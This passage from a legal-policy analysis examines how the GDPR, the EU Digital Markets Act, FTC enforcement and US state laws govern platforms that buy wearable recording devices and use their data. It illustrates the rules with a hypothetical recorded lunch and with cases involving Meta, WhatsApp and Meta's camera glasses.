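The FTC's case against Ring relied on consumer-protection law, and in Google–Fitbit the European Commission left privacy itself to other regulators. Régibeau likewise preferred general bans on harmful uses of data over blocking one merger. In Europe, the GDPR applies to companies generally, and the DMA adds duties for gatekeepers. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so people there depend mainly on companies' own promises and state laws.

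### What the GDPR requires after a sale

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract with them or a legitimate interest that outweighs theirs. It must also state why it collects the data. It can reuse the data for another purpose if that purpose is compatible with the first. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the reuse could affect the person. If the new purpose is incompatible, the company generally needs consent.

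These rules apply in full after a change of owner. If a platform buys the shares of a wristband maker, the maker remains responsible for its customers' data, and the platform needs its own legal basis to receive any of it. If the platform buys the database itself, it becomes responsible for the data and normally has a month to tell the people concerned. Consent must be specific, so a customer who agreed to daily summaries has not agreed to advertising by a new owner.

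The GDPR gives health data stronger protection. Companies need explicit consent to process it unless an exception applies, and a commercial interest is not an exception. The Court of Justice interprets "health data" broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription, because the order allows conclusions about someone's health.

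When WhatsApp began sharing user data with its owner, Facebook, in 2016, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner ordered Facebook to stop collecting German users' data. In 2021, the Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million for failing to explain properly how it used data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. That decision, which WhatsApp challenged in court, also covered people who had never used WhatsApp but whose numbers were in a user's phone. Data-protection law therefore reached bystanders and conduct that the merger clearance had not addressed, but the fine came seven years after the purchase.

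### The DMA's limit on combining data

Article 5(2) of the DMA restricts how gatekeepers combine personal data. The Commission designates certain "core platform services" of each gatekeeper, such as Amazon's marketplace and advertising business, or Facebook, Instagram and Meta's advertising business. The gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of these with data from any of its other services, or use personal data from either service in the other, unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. A recording wristband counts as another service, even if few people own one.

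The gatekeeper cannot rely on a contract or its own legitimate interest instead of consent. It must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service, and it may repeat the request only once a year. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for making EU users either pay for Facebook and Instagram or agree to have their data combined.

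These limits apply whether the gatekeeper bought the device or built it. For example, Apple would need consent to combine Siri Recap's transcripts with App Store data.

### A recorded lunch

Suppose a gatekeeper with an online shop buys a wristband maker that has customers in Belgium. Lena wears her wristband to lunch with Tom, who doesn't own one. She mentions her worn-out running shoes and her asthma, and he mentions his diabetes.

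| What the platform does | What it needs from Lena | What it needs from Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the lunch for Lena | A contract, and explicit consent for the asthma | Unsettled |
| Recommends running shoes in its shop | Separate consent under the DMA | Nothing, if it uses only Lena's words |
| Uses the asthma to choose adverts for Lena | Explicit consent, covering both laws | Nothing, if it uses only Lena's words |
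| Uses the diabetes to choose adverts for Tom | Lena cannot consent for him | His explicit consent |
| Trains an AI model on the whole recording | Explicit consent, since it contains health data | His explicit consent |
| Uses Lena's health remarks to price insurance, without shop or advertising data | Explicit consent under the GDPR; Article 5(2) does not apply | Nothing, if it uses only Lena's words |

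Tom's position in the first row is unsettled because the GDPR exempts people who process data for purely private purposes. The exemption does not cover companies that supply the means of processing. Lena may not qualify for it either, since the Court of Justice held in *Ryneš* (2014) that using a home camera that films the street was not a purely private activity. The platform could argue that it only transcribes on Lena's instructions, but that argument fails once it uses the transcripts for its own advertising or AI.

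Tom has strong legal rights to ask the platform for his data and object to its use, but to use them he has to know that Lena's wristband was recording and who made it. The platform may reply that it cannot tell which voice is his, and the GDPR does not require it to identify him just to answer his request. If it built a system to recognise his voice, it would hold more sensitive data about him than it does now.

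### Meta v Bundeskartellamt

In 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from requiring users to let it combine their Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites. The regulator treated the terms as an abuse of a dominant position, partly because they broke data-protection rules. Facebook objected that a competition regulator had no authority to apply the GDPR.

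The Court of Justice ruled for the authority on that point in July 2023. A competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs the finding to establish an abuse. It must follow any existing decision by a data-protection regulator or court on the same conduct, and consult the regulator if it is in doubt. The Court reasoned that access to personal data had become a significant part of competition between digital companies, so an authority that ignored data-protection rules would overlook how those companies compete.

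Two other parts of the ruling matter for recording devices. The Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on using sensitive data covers the whole set. A full day of conversation will nearly always include a remark about someone's health, politics or sex life. The Court also held that people can validly consent to a dominant company's terms, but that dominance is an important factor in judging whether they consented freely. They must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without losing the whole service, though the company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for a version without those uses.

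The ruling concerned abuse of dominance, not mergers. Its reasoning could encourage merger authorities to study data-protection law more closely, but that would not always make them stricter. An authority might conclude that a deal is harmless because the buyer cannot legally combine the data and therefore will not. The Commission used a version of this argument in Microsoft–LinkedIn, when it counted privacy law among the limits on what Microsoft could do with the data. The argument depends on privacy law being enforced, which can take years. The Bundeskartellamt's case against Meta ended in October 2024, more than five years after the authority's decision, when Meta withdrew its appeal.

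### American law and the promises a startup has made

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. In April 2014, after Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp, Jessica Rich, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, warned both companies that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still apply after the sale. To use existing data in ways that materially contradicted those promises, the companies would need users' affirmative consent. For data collected later, she recommended giving users at least a chance to opt out.

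WhatsApp changed its terms two years later and gave existing users 30 days to opt out of having their data used for Facebook's adverts. Privacy groups complained that this fell short of consent, but the FTC is not known to have brought a case over it.

The same principle protects Bee's customers. If Amazon secretly began storing audio, that would contradict Bee's public statement, and the FTC could sue. But Amazon could openly change the policy for future conversations, because the FTC's power over deception doesn't require a company to keep making the same promise. Meta asked Limitless' customers to accept new terms, as the FTC's warning recommends for a material change. The FTC has less to enforce if a startup never promised its customers much.

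The FTC also cannot normally fine a company for a first deceptive statement, though it can seek fines when a company breaks an FTC order or certain rules. In July 2026, the FTC and authorities in California and Utah sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers for allegedly telling customers their health information would stay private and then sharing it with advertising platforms, according to Gardner Law's *FTC Targets Health Data Sharing and Privacy Claims*. Hughes (2026) reports in *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* that the company called the claims "baseless".

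### State laws on faces, voices and health

Some state laws protect people who never accepted a device's terms. Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's face scan or voiceprint (measurements that identify a person by voice). People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its use of face recognition.

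Whether these laws apply depends on how a device works. Under the Illinois law, neither an ordinary recording of Tom's voice nor a transcript is a voiceprint. But an app that recognises him across several recordings, as Limitless' app may, could create a voiceprint. The laws can also lead companies to change products before anyone sues, as apparently happened with Ring's Familiar Faces.

Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health data outside hospitals, including health facts that a company infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect or share this data beyond what the customer's requested service requires, and individuals can sue. The law has strict rules on selling health data, but they exempt a transfer to the buyer in a merger as long as the buyer complies with the law afterwards. A platform can therefore acquire a tracker company's records by buying the company, though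 the law still regulates what it does with them.

State consumer law can also impose large penalties on companies that mislead people. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false statements about its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That is five times Meta's 2020 federal settlement. Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues* reports that Meta had argued that the state proved no harm and that the penalty should be at most $3.45 billion.

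### The withdrawn policy on health apps

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires companies that hold personal health records outside the ordinary health-privacy law to tell customers and the agency about a breach. In its *Statement of the Commission On Breaches by Health Apps* (2021), the FTC took the position that the rule covered health apps and connected devices that can draw information from several sources, and that breaches included disclosure without the user's authorisation as well as hacking. On that reading, a tracker maker that passed sleep records to its new owner's advertising business without permission would have to notify its customers.

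The FTC withdrew the statement on 9 September 2026. Johnson (2026), in *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*, reports that the vote was unanimous and that all the commissioners were Republican appointees. The rule still covers health apps, an FTC spokesperson told CyberScoop, although the article's title suggests that the duty has ended. The FTC wrote its interpretation into the rule in 2024, and its *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives that change as one reason for the withdrawal, along with the statement's "minimal benefit" and President Trump's policy of deregulation.

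The withdrawal therefore changed little in law. A future commission would have to amend the rule to remove the duty, though it could also enforce the rule less. The rule may not cover a pendant that only transcribes speech. It is more likely to cover Bee, because Bee can also draw on health readings from HealthKit.

### Who oversees Meta's privacy settlement?

The FTC has more power over Meta than over most companies because Meta is already under an FTC privacy order. FindLaw's *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc* recounts that Facebook accepted an FTC privacy order in 2012 and that the agency concluded in 2019 that Facebook had broken it. In 2020 the company agreed to a $5 billion penalty, new privacy duties and an outside assessor. A federal court approved the settlement, and the FTC then issued the detailed terms as its own order.

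In 2023 the FTC cited deficiencies found by the assessor and proposed tougher terms, including a pause on new features and limits on using minors' data. According to its announcement that May, Meta would also have had to get users' consent to future face recognition and honour the earlier privacy commitments of any company it bought. This last requirement would have been directly relevant to Limitless.

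Meta argues that only the court can change its settlement with the FTC. The FTC (2024) found that it could change the settlement itself, subject to Meta's appeal. In May 2025 an appeals court held that the detailed terms were part of the court's order, so the lower court had to hear Meta's objections. The government replied in April 2026 that the law lets the FTC modify its own order, with court review afterwards (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt*, 2026). Meta's lawyer repeated at a hearing in November that only the court has jurisdiction (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

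The 2020 terms still bind Meta while the dispute continues. But three and a half years after the FTC proposed the new terms, none has taken effect, and Meta has bought a recording startup in the meantime. A merger authority, by contrast, can settle commitments before the companies combine, when the buyer most wants its approval.

### Meta's use of AI conversations for advertising

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI, both voice and text, to personalise the content and adverts they see on its platforms. For example, someone who chats about hiking may then see adverts for hiking boots (Meta, 2025). Meta does not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive topics to choose adverts. It also does not combine data from accounts that the user has kept separate.

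The policy covers what a wearer says to the AI in Meta's glasses. Fortune (2025) reported that interactions through the microphones on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses would count as advertising signals. Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* confirms that the policy's term "AI at Meta" includes the glasses' AI features. According to UploadVR, this was Meta's first move to earn money from the glasses after customers buy them.

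Meta does not necessarily use everything its glasses could hear. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), which took effect five months before the advertising change, a voice interaction begins with a wake word, a touch or an accidental activation. It includes background sound, so it can include a bystander's voice. Meta stores recordings and transcripts for up to a year by default, and human reviewers may listen to the recordings. A spoken request for hiking routes can influence adverts, but the notice does not mention advertising, so it is unclear whether a friend's remark in the background can too.

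Meta can also learn about people from what others tell its AI. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's policy covers information about a user that someone else provides.

*Meta to use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025) reported that the policy Meta announced excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea, at least initially. Two months later, Limitless withdrew from all three. Meta did not give a legal reason for either choice, but together they are fair evidence that strict privacy law can deter a company before any regulator brings a case. In the United States, by contrast, 36 campaign groups asked the FTC to suspend the policy under the 2020 settlement, objecting that users could not opt out. The FTC is not known to have done so.

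### The Senate inquiry into Meta's glasses

Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 29 October 2026, arguing that Meta had recognised the risk to bystanders before it launched its first glasses in 2021 and sold them anyway. Yildirim (2026), in *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*, describes the incidents behind the letter. Men had secretly filmed women and posted the videos. Swedish journalists found that contractors labelling AI data for Meta in Kenya were viewing sexual footage from the glasses, and Meta ended that contract. More than 70 people have since sued, according to Cole (2026), in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*.

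The senators asked what imagery Meta uses to train AI, whether it had tested for misuse such as voyeurism, and whether people can have their biometric data deleted. They wrote that training AI on intimate images is in itself an invasion of privacy if the people shown have not consented, "as is inherently the case for most bystanders". In March, senators had asked Meta how it would get consent to face recognition from everyone its glasses capture (Office of Senator Markey (2026)).

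Meta had already updated the glasses in August so that they would not record with the indicator light covered, and had introduced glasses without a camera in September. These changes help against covert filming, but they do not limit what Meta does with the footage it obtains.

Meta had until 25 November to answer the two senators' letter, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026). The letter could not compel a reply, and a public one is hard to find. Still, the senators asked questions that no merger review would have raised, because they concerned people whom merger control leaves out and a product that Meta mainly developed itself.

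### What valid consent leaves untouched

| Problem | Privacy and platform law | Merger control |
|---|---|---|
| The owner changes how it uses data years later | Can act at any time | Can act only through commitments made at the time of the deal, while they last |
| A device records a bystander | Some rights, hard to use | No direct protection |
| A platform builds a recorder itself | Covered | Not covered |
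| The buyer drops its own competing device | Not covered | Covered |
| Customers consent, and the data strengthens a dominant company | Mostly permitted | Can block the deal or impose conditions |

In the last row, suppose that all of a wristband's users freely and explicitly consent to share their conversations with the acquiring platform's shop. The platform then satisfies both the GDPR and Article 5(2). If the conversations complement its own data, it can still sell wristbands at a price that an independent maker cannot match. Lena's consent protects her right to decide about her data, but it doesn't protect a competing wristband maker, or Lena if that maker closes and she has less choice.

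Privacy rules can favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that a week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology companies and the market for their services was 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to others. Much of the change had faded by the end of 2018. A platform that owns both the wristband and the shop also has to persuade customers to trust just one company, whereas two independent companies have to explain why data passes between them.

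Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given competitors some help by letting owners of connected devices have the data their devices generate sent to another company. A rival health app could get a tracker's pulse readings this way, though recorded audio and the maker's own inferences appear to fall outside the right. The law bars gatekeepers from receiving data this way because they already hold so much, but it does not stop a gatekeeper from buying the tracker's maker and then asking customers for consent to use their data.

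Under the DMA, the Commission can temporarily ban a gatekeeper from making certain acquisitions if it finds that the company has systematically broken its duties, which requires at least three infringement decisions within eight years. The ban can cover other digital or data-collecting businesses affected by the breach. A gatekeeper that complies with Article 5(2) faces no such ban, however much data its customers agree to share.
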